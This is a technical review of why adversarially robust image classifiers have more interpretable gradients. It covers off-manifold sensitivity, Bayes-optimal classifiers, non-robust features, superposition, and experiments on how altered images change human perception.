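Srinivas and colleagues prove that for normally distributed noise the two ratios become equal as the noise shrinks to zero, so a classifier has one property exactly when it has the other. The proof is short. For a small change u, a first-order Taylor expansion gives f(x + u) − f(x) ≈ g·u. The entries of u are independent, with mean zero and variance σ², so squaring the sum and averaging makes the cross terms vanish:

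E[(g·u)²] = σ²‖g‖²

The same calculation for the off-manifold part of the noise gives σ²‖P⊥g‖². Dividing this by σ²‖g‖² gives ‖P⊥g‖² / ‖g‖², the off-manifold share of the gradient. With larger noise the equality can fail, because the manifold is curved and a long step away from one part of it may end on another.

Suppose a picture had only two pixel values, x₁ and x₂, and x₂ was zero in every real picture, so that the data lay on the horizontal axis. A linear model with weights (1, 5) computes x₁ + 5x₂, and its gradient is (1, 5) everywhere. The squared length of the gradient is 1 + 25 = 26, and the vertical component, which points away from the data, contributes 25 of that, a share of 0.96. The second weight has no effect on real pictures because it always multiplies zero. But an attacker can change x₂, and raising it by 0.2 raises the output by 1, as much as raising x₁ by 1.

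A share of 0.96 is also about what chance would produce on CIFAR-10. Srinivas and colleagues model the dataset's manifold with 128 dimensions, so a gradient in a random direction would have 96% of its squared length off the manifold.

### Why the off-data part exists and why it is cheap to remove

The theorem links two properties but does not show that robust training produces either of them. Showing that requires explaining where the 5 in the example comes from. The data do not require this value, which is left over from the random weights the network started with. Training adjusts each first-layer weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, and the second input is always zero, so the second weight never changes.

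Melamed and colleagues proved that the same happens in a two-layer network if the data lie in a flat subspace and training changes only the first layer. With high probability, the off-data part of the gradient is at least √(½ab) long, where a is the share of neurons active for the picture and b is the share of directions that lead off the data. If half the neurons are active and nine tenths of the directions lead off the data, this is about 0.47. When the directions off the data greatly outnumber the neurons, there is a single off-data direction that can flip the label of any data point, though the distance required varies from point to point.

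A penalty on the size of the weights shrinks the unused weight towards zero. If the training loss includes ½λ(w₁² + w₂²), each step multiplies that weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size. With η and λ both set to 0.01, the weight would fall from 5 to 0.05 in about 46,000 steps. This doesn't worsen the fit, because the model's answers on the axis don't depend on this weight. Shrinking the first weight would make the answers worse, so under a light penalty it stays close to 1. The model ends up with weights of almost exactly (1, 0), so its gradient points almost exactly along the axis where the data lie.

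In a linear model the weights are the gradient, so penalising one penalises the other. For deep networks, Srinivas and colleagues consider training with a penalty on the squared length of the input gradient. The on-manifold and off-manifold parts are at right angles, so the penalty splits in two:

λ‖g‖² = λ‖Pg‖² + λ‖P⊥g‖²

Reducing the on-manifold part conflicts with fitting the labels, but reducing the off-manifold part does not. The penalty combined with the classification loss therefore treats the two parts differently, even though the penalty alone treats all directions alike. This is a plausibility argument, since it assumes that a network can adjust the two parts independently, and the authors say they have no rigorous theory of why robust training has this effect. If the argument is right, experiments should show that, as the penalty grows, off-manifold sensitivity falls first and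 by itself, and accuracy drops only when on-manifold sensitivity falls too.

### The best possible classifier

A gradient can lie on the data manifold and still be irrelevant to the class. Changing the grass behind a dog keeps the photograph realistic but does not make it any less a photograph of a dog. To find out which on-manifold directions matter, Srinivas and colleagues study the Bayes-optimal classifier, which makes the fewest errors that any classifier could. It requires perfect knowledge of how probable each picture is within each class. If all classes are equally common, its probability for class i is:

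p(i | x) = p(x | i) / Σⱼ p(x | j)

Away from the manifold every term is zero and the formula breaks down, so they assume a slightly noisy version of the data, in which every picture has some probability. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives the input gradient:

∇ log p(i | x) = ∇ log p(x | i) − Σⱼ p(j | x) ∇ log p(x | j)

Each gradient on the right is a score, here the direction that makes a picture more typical of one class. The ideal gradient towards "dog" is therefore the direction that makes the picture more typical of dogs, minus the average of the directions that make it more typical of each class it might belong to. All these scores lie on the data manifold, so the result does too.

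Srinivas and colleagues divide each picture's pixels into a signal and a distractor. The distractor consists of pixels whose distribution is the same in every class, such as the grass in the background of a collection where cats and dogs appear in all the same places. The signal is the smallest set of pixels whose removal leaves only a distractor. On the distractor pixels, the score is the same for every class. Because the probabilities p(j | x) add up to one, the weighted average of the scores equals that same score, and subtracting it leaves zero. The gradient of the best classifier is therefore zero on the distractor and lies on what they call the signal manifold.

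The cancellation requires a little more than their definition provides. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object and its background have the same colour, with two colours that are equally common. The background by itself carries no information about the answer, but the best classifier has to use it. The result holds when the background also adds no information once the object is known, which is probably a fair approximation for cats and dogs.

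They then hypothesized that gradients look meaningful to people if and only if they lie on the signal manifold. To test the connection with robustness, they placed a letter "A" above or below each MNIST digit, as a distractor unrelated to the label, and added noise to one or the other. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit. An adversarially trained network showed a much larger difference, and its gradients looked meaningful.

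Few real data sets divide so neatly. When a data set has many diverse classes, the background usually reveals something about the label, so no pixels count as a distractor. Srinivas and colleagues accept that even the best classifier's gradient may then highlight the entire picture.

### What happens in trained networks

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, had already measured how much of a gradient lies on the manifold. To know the manifold exactly, they trained an image generator with ten inputs on MNIST and used it to make a new set of digits with 1,024 pixels each. They scored each gradient by dividing the length of its on-manifold part by its total length. Gradients averaged 0.31 for an ordinary network and 0.68 for an adversarially trained one, while a random direction would score about 0.1.

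These are ratios of lengths, but the theorem uses squared lengths. The robust network's ratio of 0.68 becomes 0.46 when squared, so although robust training moved the gradient towards the data, it left roughly half of the gradient's squared length off the manifold.

They also showed people the on-manifold and off-manifold parts of gradient-based explanations for MNIST digits, without telling them where the pictures came from, and asked which looked more structured. Participants chose the on-manifold part in 580 of 600 comparisons and never chose the off-manifold part. This is direct evidence that people see structure in the on-manifold part, though they weren't asked whether they recognised the digit.

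Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with four objectives, each at many strengths to cover the whole range of robust training: a penalty on the gradient, a penalty on changes in the output under noise, randomised smoothing, and adversarial training with a Euclidean limit. They estimated the tangent space at each picture with an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and reconstructs them. They then added random changes of a fixed length to the pictures, either within this space or perpendicular to it, and measured how much the output changed.

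Without robust training, the networks were more sensitive to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones. With more weight on the robust objective, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily while on-manifold sensitivity stayed about the same. Beyond a certain weight, on-manifold sensitivity fell too, and accuracy dropped sharply with it. The two sensitivities fell in the order we would expect from the argument about penalties, and the main results were consistent across the objectives.

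To measure how readable the gradients were, they compared them with the score estimated by a diffusion model, since the ideal reference, the gradient of the Bayes-optimal classifier, is not available. The diffusion model's denoiser D estimates the clean picture behind a noisy one, and the score at noise level σ is (D(x, σ) − x) / σ², which points from the picture x towards that estimate. They compared this direction with the classifier's gradient using LPIPS, which feeds two images into a network and compares its internal responses. LPIPS tracks people's judgements of similarity between ordinary images fairly well.

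Similarity to the score rose with the strength of robust training, reached a peak, and then fell. On full-size ImageNet, the team used robust networks that others had trained, and similarity rose with robustness over the available range. On ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, they trained networks far beyond that range and saw the decline again, together with a loss of accuracy. They distinguish three regimes:

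| Regime | Off-manifold sensitivity | On-manifold sensitivity | Accuracy | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High | Normal | High | Noisy |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Low | Normal | High | Most similar to the score |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Low | Falls sharply | Less and less similar to the score |

Greater robustness therefore does not always make gradients more readable. A network beyond the peak can be less sensitive to small changes than one at the peak and still have a less meaningful gradient. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that standard robustness benchmarks need rethinking, because beyond some point a classifier becomes more stable than the best possible classifier would be by ignoring differences that matter.

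The two-pixel model cannot explain the decline, because a heavier penalty only shortens its gradient, which still points along the axis. A model with two data directions suggests a possible reason. Suppose the pictures have a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in the other, and the label depends equally on both. Minimising the squared error plus λ times the squared weights gives each weight the value v/(v + λ), where v is the variance. With λ at 0.01, both weights are close to 1. With λ at 10, they are 0.91 and 0.09. The gradient still lies within the two data directions, but its component in the low-variance direction has nearly disappeared. If fine details vary less than overall colour and layout, excessive training would remove the details first.

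The choice of reference limits what these measurements can show. A score shows what would make a picture more typical in every respect, including the background, whereas the ideal gradient is a difference between scores. Similarity to the score therefore tests alignment with the data in general, and the experiment with the letter "A" is better evidence about the signal. The researchers also chose the noise level σ that made the estimated score look best. They did this before making any comparisons, so it did not favour particular classifiers, but they still selected the reference for looking right. Finally, they used gradients of raw class scores, which can differ without affecting any of the classifier's answers.

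Research on privacy provides some independent support. In a model inversion attack, someone with access to a face classifier tries to reconstruct the faces in its training set by adjusting the input of an image generator until the classifier recognises a particular person. If robust gradients point along the data, robust classifiers should be easier to attack. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, tested thirteen ways of training such classifiers and found that the success of reconstruction closely tracks adversarial robustness once the attack is adapted to the defence. They cite the off-manifold account as a possible reason, but note that alignment with the images a generator can produce differs from alignment with the signal manifold.

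### Training for the gradient directly

If off-manifold sensitivity makes a classifier easy to fool, then forcing its gradients onto the data should make it robust, even without attacks during training. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, the later version of the 2022 study on this question, trained classifiers on unaltered pictures with an additional term in the loss:

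L = L_CE(x, y) + λ Σₜ [1 − cos(∇fₜ(x), rₜ(x))]

L_CE is the usual classification loss, fₜ is the raw score for class t, and rₜ is a reference direction for changing x into a member of that class. The sum covers every class, so the network learns which changes would turn a given frog image into a deer, a truck and so on. The cosine doesn't depend on the gradient's length, so this method differs from those that penalize the gradient's size.

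They tried several kinds of reference. In the simplest, they picked one arbitrary training picture of the target class and used the difference between it and x. Others used the mean of the class or its nearest member. The most principled version subtracts a diffusion model's general score from its score for class t:

rₜ(x) = ∇ log p(x | t) − ∇ log p(x)

This is the gradient of the Bayes-optimal classifier from the previous derivation, because the general score is the average of the class scores weighted by their probabilities. Diffusion models give useful scores only for noisy pictures, so the researchers had to choose a noise level. Too much noise produces directions unrelated to the picture, and too little makes the two scores almost identical.

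They first tested the idea on points along a straight line in a plane, much like the two-pixel example. They trained two small networks, one in the ordinary way and one with references to the nearest member of the other class, and both classified every test point correctly. They then attacked both networks with changes too small to move any point to where the other class's points lie. The ordinary network's boundary ran so close to the line that its accuracy fell to 0%, while the other network's fell to 75.5%.

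The table gives results for pictures. "Aligned" networks used the score-based reference, and adversarial training used a Euclidean limit of 0.5. The attacks either had a Euclidean length of 0.5 or changed each pixel value by at most 8/255 (4/255 for STL). STL is a collection of 96-by-96-pixel pictures with only 5,000 training examples.

| Data and network | Training | Unaltered | Euclidean attack | Per-pixel attack |
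|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| | Aligned | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| | Adversarial | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | Ordinary | 80.51% | 0.87% | 0.01% |
| | Aligned | 85.75% | 61.02% | 22.10% |
| | Adversarial | 72.81% | 42.99% | 8.13% |
| STL, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 82.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| | Aligned | 74.79% | 65.96% | 43.53% |
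| | Adversarial | 54.99% | 46.04% | 23.33% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 74.36% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| | Aligned | 55.94% | 29.25% | 8.24% |
| | Adversarial | 58.05% | 30.51% | 8.03% |

Aligned training produced substantial robustness in every case and beat adversarial training where data were scarce. It usually lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures, and on CIFAR-10 it was much less robust than adversarial training designed for per-pixel attacks, which kept 37.59% accuracy under attack. Giving the alignment term more weight made the networks easier to interpret and more robust. Adding the term to adversarial training gave a small further improvement.

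The simplest reference, one arbitrary picture per class, is the most informative about concepts. Pointing the gradients towards these pictures still gave a CIFAR-10 network 46.63% accuracy under the Euclidean attack. Subtracting a picture of a frog from one of a horse produces a ghostly double image that doesn't explain how frogs and horses differ. But if the data lay in a flat subspace, the difference between any two real pictures would lie in it too. The off-manifold account therefore explains why such a crude reference works, which is harder to explain with a theory based on human-like features.

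Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained Swin transformers on the full ImageNet. They describe the gains of Ganz and colleagues' method as untested beyond small data sets and modest even on a reduced ImageNet. The sum of the gradient's absolute entries determines how far a small per-pixel attack can raise the loss, so they first added that sum to the loss as a penalty and trained only on unaltered pictures. The resulting network kept 51.58% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 56.12% for adversarial training, and took about 60% as much compute to train.

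Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) had already reported, in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, that penalising the gradient improved robustness and that people rated the remaining mistakes as more legitimate. Later researchers found the method uncompetitive on large data sets. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trace much of the difference to the networks' activation functions, the simple non-linear steps between layers. With ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, a penalised ResNet-50 reached 6.82% robust accuracy. Replacing ReLU with GeLU, a smooth curve of similar shape, raised this to 30.00%, while adversarial training gained only about one percentage point from the change.

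They also compared gradients with the edges in each picture, which a standard filter finds by measuring how abruptly brightness changes. In an ordinary network, gradient size had a correlation of −0.45 with edge strength, so the largest gradient entries tended to fall in flat areas. In both kinds of robust network, the correlation was +0.56. The researchers then trained a network to align its gradients with the edges, without penalizing their size or using attacks. It reached 35.02% robust accuracy, which they take as significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness.

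That conclusion is too strong, because an edge filter has no information about classes or about people and marks a fence as readily as a horse. The experiment shows that imposing a very simple property of pictures on the gradient brings considerable robustness. It also shows again that readability is a poor measure of robustness. This network's class gradients followed the edges slightly more closely than the adversarially trained network's did (0.61 against 0.56), yet this network was far easier to fool.

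### A match with the data and not with people

People play almost no part in this explanation. They took the photographs and labelled them, and the measure used to compare the gradients with the score was calibrated on their judgements, but the derivation uses only the distribution of the pictures and the loss. People find the resulting gradients meaningful because they know what pictures of dogs look like. A robust classifier of an unfamiliar kind of medical scan should have gradients just as close to its data, but most people would find them meaningless.

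In related work on explanations, Bordt and colleagues point out that a random direction within the tangent space looks structured even though it does not depend on the classifier. They also found some of the data manifold's structure in the gradients of networks trained on random labels, from which the networks could not learn any concept. Finally, they prove that a classifier with no errors can have gradients perpendicular to the manifold at nearly half of all pictures, so a correct concept does not guarantee a readable gradient.

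A gradient may resemble a picture without reflecting what pictures have in common. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, study cases where training examples are too few or too scattered to reveal a manifold. They treat the classifier as linear near a training picture x. Let v be the difference between the gradients of the correct class and a rival class. The distance from x to the boundary between the two classes is then v·x / ‖v‖ plus a term from the model's constant offsets, which they assume to be bounded. For a fixed x, the first term is largest when v points in the same direction as x. The most robust gradient is then a copy of the training picture, which would be perfectly readable.

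Off-manifold robustness also does not determine what a classifier does far from the data. The two-pixel model with weights (1, 0) gives the same answer for (3, 1000) as for (3, 0), although nothing like (3, 1000) has ever occurred. Trained networks are less extreme, and Salvatore and colleagues found that more robust ones have perceptual manifolds with fewer dimensions. But a gradient measured at real photographs contains no information about such distant points.

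A network could match the Bayes-optimal classifier perfectly and still not have human concepts, because the signal is whatever helps to predict the label in a particular collection of pictures. Santurkar and colleagues' network apparently associated blue skies with horses. If the horses in its training set did appear under blue skies more often than the zebras, the sky was part of the signal, and the best possible classifier for those pictures would have used it too.

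## Which features robust training keeps and which it drops

Robust classifiers usually make more mistakes on unaltered pictures than ordinary ones do. Losing off-manifold sensitivity should barely reduce a classifier's accuracy, so the extra mistakes suggest that robust training also removes useful features. Tsipras and colleagues devised a small artificial task that shows how this can happen.

### One strong feature and a hundred weak ones

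Each example in the task has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature, x₁, equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. The other features are weak. Each is normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1. Suppose there are 100 of them and η is 0.3.

A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 62% of the time. The average of all 100 still has mean 0.3y, but its standard deviation is only 1/√100 = 0.1. It has the wrong sign only when it falls three standard deviations short, so a classifier that uses it is right about 99.9% of the time.

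An attacker who can move every feature by up to 0.6 can shift each weak feature against the label by that amount. This changes the mean of their average from 0.3y to −0.3y, and the same classifier is then wrong about 99.9% of the time. No single weak feature looks suspicious, because each normally varies by more than 0.6. The strong feature moves from 1 to 0.4 and keeps its sign, so a classifier that relies only on x₁ is still right 95% of the time.

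Under adversarial training, it is therefore best to ignore the weak features. With a positive weight w, a weak feature contributes 0.3w on average towards the right answer, but the attacker can subtract 0.6w, which leaves −0.3w. A negative weight is even worse, so the best weight is zero. The strong feature contributes 0.95w − 0.05w = 0.9w on average, and 0.3w remains after the attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove a version of this for a common type of linear classifier, with slightly stronger weak features (η of at least 0.4 in this example). Ordinary training gives more than 99% accuracy without an attack and less than 1% under attack, while adversarial training gives 95% with or without one.

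They also prove that no classifier can avoid the trade-off. After the attack, a positive example with a correct strong feature looks exactly like an unaltered negative example with an incorrect one. Examples with an incorrect strong feature make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with 99% accuracy gets at most a fifth of them wrong. It therefore gets at most a fifth of the other 95% right when they are attacked, which limits its accuracy under attack to 19%.

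The best possible classifier for this task computes 2.94x₁ + 0.6(x₂ + … + x₁₀₁), so the weak features account for 81% of the squared length of its gradient. If each feature were a pixel, this gradient would look like a bright dot on a grey background, while the robust classifier's gradient would show only the dot.

The haze in this example lies on the data manifold, and even the Bayes-optimal classifier has it, so the off-manifold account does not explain why robust training removes it. Classifiers trained on real data probably have both on-manifold and off-manifold sensitivity. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, while the robust one gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust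 classifier.

### Useful features that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs contain many such weak features and that ordinary networks rely on them. They defined a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, and robustly useful if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each picture. The weak features in the artificial task are useful but not robust, because the attack lowers that average from 0.3 to −0.3.

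To find out whether non-robust features are enough to classify real pictures, the researchers built a training set that looks mislabelled. For each training picture, they chose a new class, added a small adversarial change that made an ordinary network assign the picture to that class, and gave the picture the new label. A person might see a dog labelled "cat", with no visible trace of a cat. The researchers then trained new networks on these pictures in the ordinary way and tested them on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

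| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| New class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| New class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy. The last row is the strongest evidence because every picture of a given class received the same wrong label in that version. A network that learned from the visible animals would have learned to give every dog that wrong label, and would have scored close to zero on the test. In the random version, traces of visible features in the adversarial changes could have helped a little, but Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found that it accounts for only a small amount of accuracy.

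Ilyas and colleagues also built a data set meant to contain mainly the features a robust network uses. They started from randomly chosen pictures and altered each one until a robust network represented it almost as it represented a given training picture. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training on the new pictures gave 85.4% accuracy, and 48.2% under attacks of Euclidean length 0.25. Ordinary training on the original pictures gave only 4.5% under the same attacks. When the researchers made the new pictures with an ordinary network instead, the classifier reached 87.7% accuracy but only 0.8% under attack. Robustness therefore depends partly on which features the training pictures contain, although adversarial training on the originals gave much higher accuracy under attack, at 82.5%.

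These experiments show that pictures contain patterns that people don't notice but that predict the labels of new photographs. They don't show that every adversarial example uses such patterns. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial changes that fool one network but not others trained the same way, and networks could not learn to classify from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one network's weights.

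If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the noisy gradient of an ordinary classifier accurately shows features the classifier uses, and people find the gradient meaningless because those features are meaningless to them. The classifier's concept of a dog would then differ from ours even for pictures that we and the classifier both label correctly.

### Features that share space

Superposition can also make a gradient noisy, even when the network's features are ordinary. A layer with 20 neurons can represent only 20 features without overlap, since only 20 directions in a 20-dimensional space can all be at right angles. If features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from most inputs, a network can do better with superposition, which means storing more features in overlapping directions and tolerating some interference.

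Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in small networks that compress a list of feature values x into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and a negative b removes small amounts of interference. Without superposition, the first row of WᵀW is (1, 0, 0, …), so the reconstruction of the first feature depends only on that feature. With superposition, the zeros become small positive and negative numbers, so an attacker can also alter the reconstruction by changing any of the corresponding features.

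Suppose a network stores five features in two dimensions, as five arrows 72 degrees apart. The first row is then (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31). An attacker with a budget of 0.1 who changes only the first feature can raise the first reading, before b and ReLU, by 0.1. Spreading the same budget over the other four features instead raises it by 0.12. Natural inputs rarely contain the combination of features this requires, so the network does well in training but is still easy to attack.

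Elhage and colleagues limited attacks to a tenth of the average input's length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminated it only when the attacks used in training reached 80% of the input's length. They declined to speculate about how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

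Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, proposed that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions, with and without adversarial training. The robust networks stored fewer features per dimension. In the pair of networks they examined for interference between features, the average was about twice as high in the non-robust network as in the robust one. Vulnerability did not depend only on the total amount of superposition, since it fell temporarily when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

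No one knows the true features of a full-size network, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to study ImageNet classifiers. These are networks trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of learned directions, which researchers treat as estimates of the features. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders rebuilt the activity of more robust ResNet-18 networks more accurately, as one would expect if those networks had less superposition. Attacks on the classifier also increased the number of active directions in its last stage from 126 to 351. Both results fit the hypothesis, but a robust network's activity might be easier to rebuild for another reason, such as containing less detail about the picture.

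There is more direct evidence that attacks follow the pattern of interference. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained linear networks to say which of several classes had the most evidence in a list of numbers. A matrix E compresses the list, and a vector wⱼ reads out the score for class j. The change that does most to turn an answer from class j into class k is proportional to

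Eᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

Attacks found by gradient search matched this direction with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. Attacks on one network fooled a second network 5% of the time when the inputs were uncorrelated, and 98% of the time when correlations in the data forced the networks to arrange their features the same way. When the compressed layer had a dimension for every class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

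The researchers then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the final scores. An attack that made a model classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". The overlap between the classes' read-out vectors predicted these side effects with a correlation of 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but may not be necessary.

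In Ilyas and colleagues' explanation, ordinary networks use features that people lack. If superposition is the main cause instead, an ordinary network might detect ears and muzzles much as a robust one does. Its gradient would look like noise because the most efficient way to change the "ear" feature also changes hundreds of unrelated features that overlap with it. Robust training would then make existing concepts easier to see without making them more human. The two explanations can both be partly true. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the mislabelled training set worked because its adversarial changes contained mixtures of useful features.

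### Does robust training reduce the number of features?

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to connect the two accounts. He gave a 20-dimensional network 100 features to store. Thirty were strong, with values multiplied by 6, and 70 were weak, with values multiplied by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels he tested, while the ordinary network kept all 100 at the two highest levels. Fewer features need less overlap, so dropping the non-robust ones reduces superposition.

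The experiment supports this mechanism, but its settings almost guarantee the outcome. The attacks had a length of about 1, and weak features never exceeded 0.2, so an attacker could create or erase any weak feature. "Non-robust" here means small compared with the attack. The network was also trained to reconstruct a list rather than predict labels, so the experiment can't show which features a classifier would drop.

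Adversarial training does not always reduce the number of features in larger networks. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimated the number of features from how evenly a sparse autoencoder spreads its activity over its learned directions. If pᵢ is the share of total activity in direction i, the effective number of features is exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), which equals 50 when 50 directions share the activity equally. Adversarial training as much as doubled this number in networks that distinguished two classes, but lowered it by up to 60% with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers and rose as much as fourfold in the late ones. Wider networks tended to gain features, while narrow ones tended to lose them.

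This contradicts the simple prediction that robust training always reduces superposition, though the evidence on both sides relies on imperfect proxies for the number of real features. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) judge that controlled examples link overlapping features to vulnerability, but that nobody has established how common or necessary this mechanism is in deep networks generally. Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks with spare capacity may replace uninterpretable shortcuts with richer features closer to human ones, but they did not measure interpretability.

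### Surviving an attack does not make a feature human

Tsipras and colleagues don't specify what the strong feature in their artificial task represents. Robust training keeps it because it is large compared with the attack and agrees with the label. Robust training would keep a large watermark printed on every photograph of a horse for the same reasons.

Robust training can also remove features that people rely on. For example, a classifier might inspect photographs of pipes for cracks. If a hairline crack covers 100 pixels and is darker than the surrounding metal by a tenth of the full brightness range, it changes a colour photograph by a Euclidean length of about 1.7. A classifier trained to withstand any change of length up to 3 has to give the same answer with or without the crack, even though the crack is all an inspector cares about. This kind of training favours features that are large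 in pixel space, which are often, but not necessarily, the ones people notice.

### How much resemblance the threat model supplies

Robust networks ignore faint noise, as people do, partly by design. Researchers limit attacks to changes that people would ignore, and robust training then teaches the network to ignore them too. Tsipras and colleagues say that the allowed changes encode "some prior for human perception", and Ilyas and colleagues write of a "human-selected notion of similarity". The agreement is therefore weak evidence that a robust network arrived at human concepts by itself.

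One can reply that the readable structure goes far beyond what the threat model specifies. A limit on the length of a perturbation is a single number, with no information about muzzles or wings. The limit also applies only near the training images, but robust networks produce recognisable images far outside that range, even when the networks were trained with random noise instead of attacks.

A calculation by Ilyas and colleagues helps to separate the two contributions. They consider two classes that follow normal distributions centred on μ and −μ, with the same variances. Suppose μ is (1, 0.3) and the variances are 1 and 0.01. The best classifier divides each entry of μ by the variance in that direction, which gives a gradient of (1, 30), almost entirely in the second direction. Adversarial training with a limit on Euclidean length learns the same μ but replaces each variance v with

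v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4)

where λ gets smaller as the attack gets stronger. With λ at 10, the learned variances are 1.19 and 0.14, and the gradient becomes (0.84, 2.19). The second entry is now only 2.6 times the first, compared with 30 times before, and the gradient has turned towards the line that joins the centres of the two classes.

In this model, the class centres come entirely from the data, and the extra variance comes from the attacker's measure of distance, which people chose. A measure that counted changes in the second direction as much smaller than changes in the first would have changed where the gradient points. The reply is right that the threat model doesn't supply the muzzle, but the photographs and their labels can supply it without any assumption about human-like concepts. Training networks against changes that people do notice, or with a measure of distance unrelated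 to human vision, would show how much the gradients' readability depends on the choice of threat model.

### Easier to interpret, whether or not the concepts match

For engineers who want to understand a network, recognisable features may matter more than a match with human concepts. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued for robustness on these grounds in a series of posts that began in February 2023 with *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I*. He reviewed evidence that methods for making networks robust tend to make them easier to interpret, and that methods for making them easier to interpret tend to make them robust. For instance, penalties that make a network's explanations clearer often make it harder to fool. He also pointed out that adversarially trained networks are better models of the human visual system and that their features transfer better to new tasks.

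Casper regarded the mislabelled training set as strong evidence that networks use real but uninterpretable features, but he was more doubtful about superposition. He argued that a network that has learned more features also gives an attacker more features to exploit, which could explain the correlation in the toy models without interference. He also noted that deep, narrow networks had proved more robust than shallow, wide ones, even though he would have expected more superposition in narrow layers. A commenter disputed that expectation because two networks with the same features and the same number of neurons could have similar amounts of superposition.

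He concluded that if ordinary networks rely partly on useful features that people cannot see, explanations based on human intuition will always leave something out. Ilyas and colleagues had similarly warned that no explanation of such a network can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. Robust training helps by removing some of the features that people cannot follow. This helps even if the remaining features are not the right ones. An engineer who can see that a network associates horses with blue sky, for example, can add photographs of horses under grey skies to the training data.

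## Whether images made from robust models change what people see

Most of the evidence so far comes from researchers who looked at gradients and synthesised pictures and found them meaningful. But a researcher viewing the gradient for "dog" already knows to look for a dog, and the display usually increases the contrast to make faint patterns visible. The same researcher might not notice the pattern if it were added to a photograph of a frog at its true strength.

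Showing altered photographs to people who don't know the purpose of the alteration is a harder test. If a network's output implies that a certain change turns a frog into a dog, experimenters can count how often people agree. For ordinary networks, the prediction nearly always fails. A success also shows more than readability does, because the change has altered the category people assign to the picture.

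### Steering people's answers

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, ran this test with four ResNet-50 networks. One had ordinary training, and the other three had adversarial training against image changes of Euclidean length up to 1, 3 and 10 respectively. They used each network's gradient to alter photographs of nine kinds of animal. In one experiment they moved the picture away from the correct answer, and any wrong answer counted as a success. In another they moved it towards a chosen one of the other eight animals.

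The main comparisons used changes of length up to 30, ten times the limit for the network trained at 3. Spread evenly over the picture, a change of length 30 alters each pixel value by about 20/255. That length is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, which is 130. The researchers chose 30 because they estimated that people's answers are stable under random noise up to that length.

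The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then had unlimited time to choose one of nine labels. Some trials showed a plain blue circle or triangle instead, so that the researchers could estimate how often each person clicked carelessly and correct for it.

When the network trained at 3 guided the changes, about 90% of people's answers at length 30 no longer matched the original animal. Changes of the same length from the ordinary network had very little effect. Steering people toward a chosen animal worked less often. With the networks trained at 3 and 10, people chose the intended animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Changes from the ordinary network did not steer their answers.

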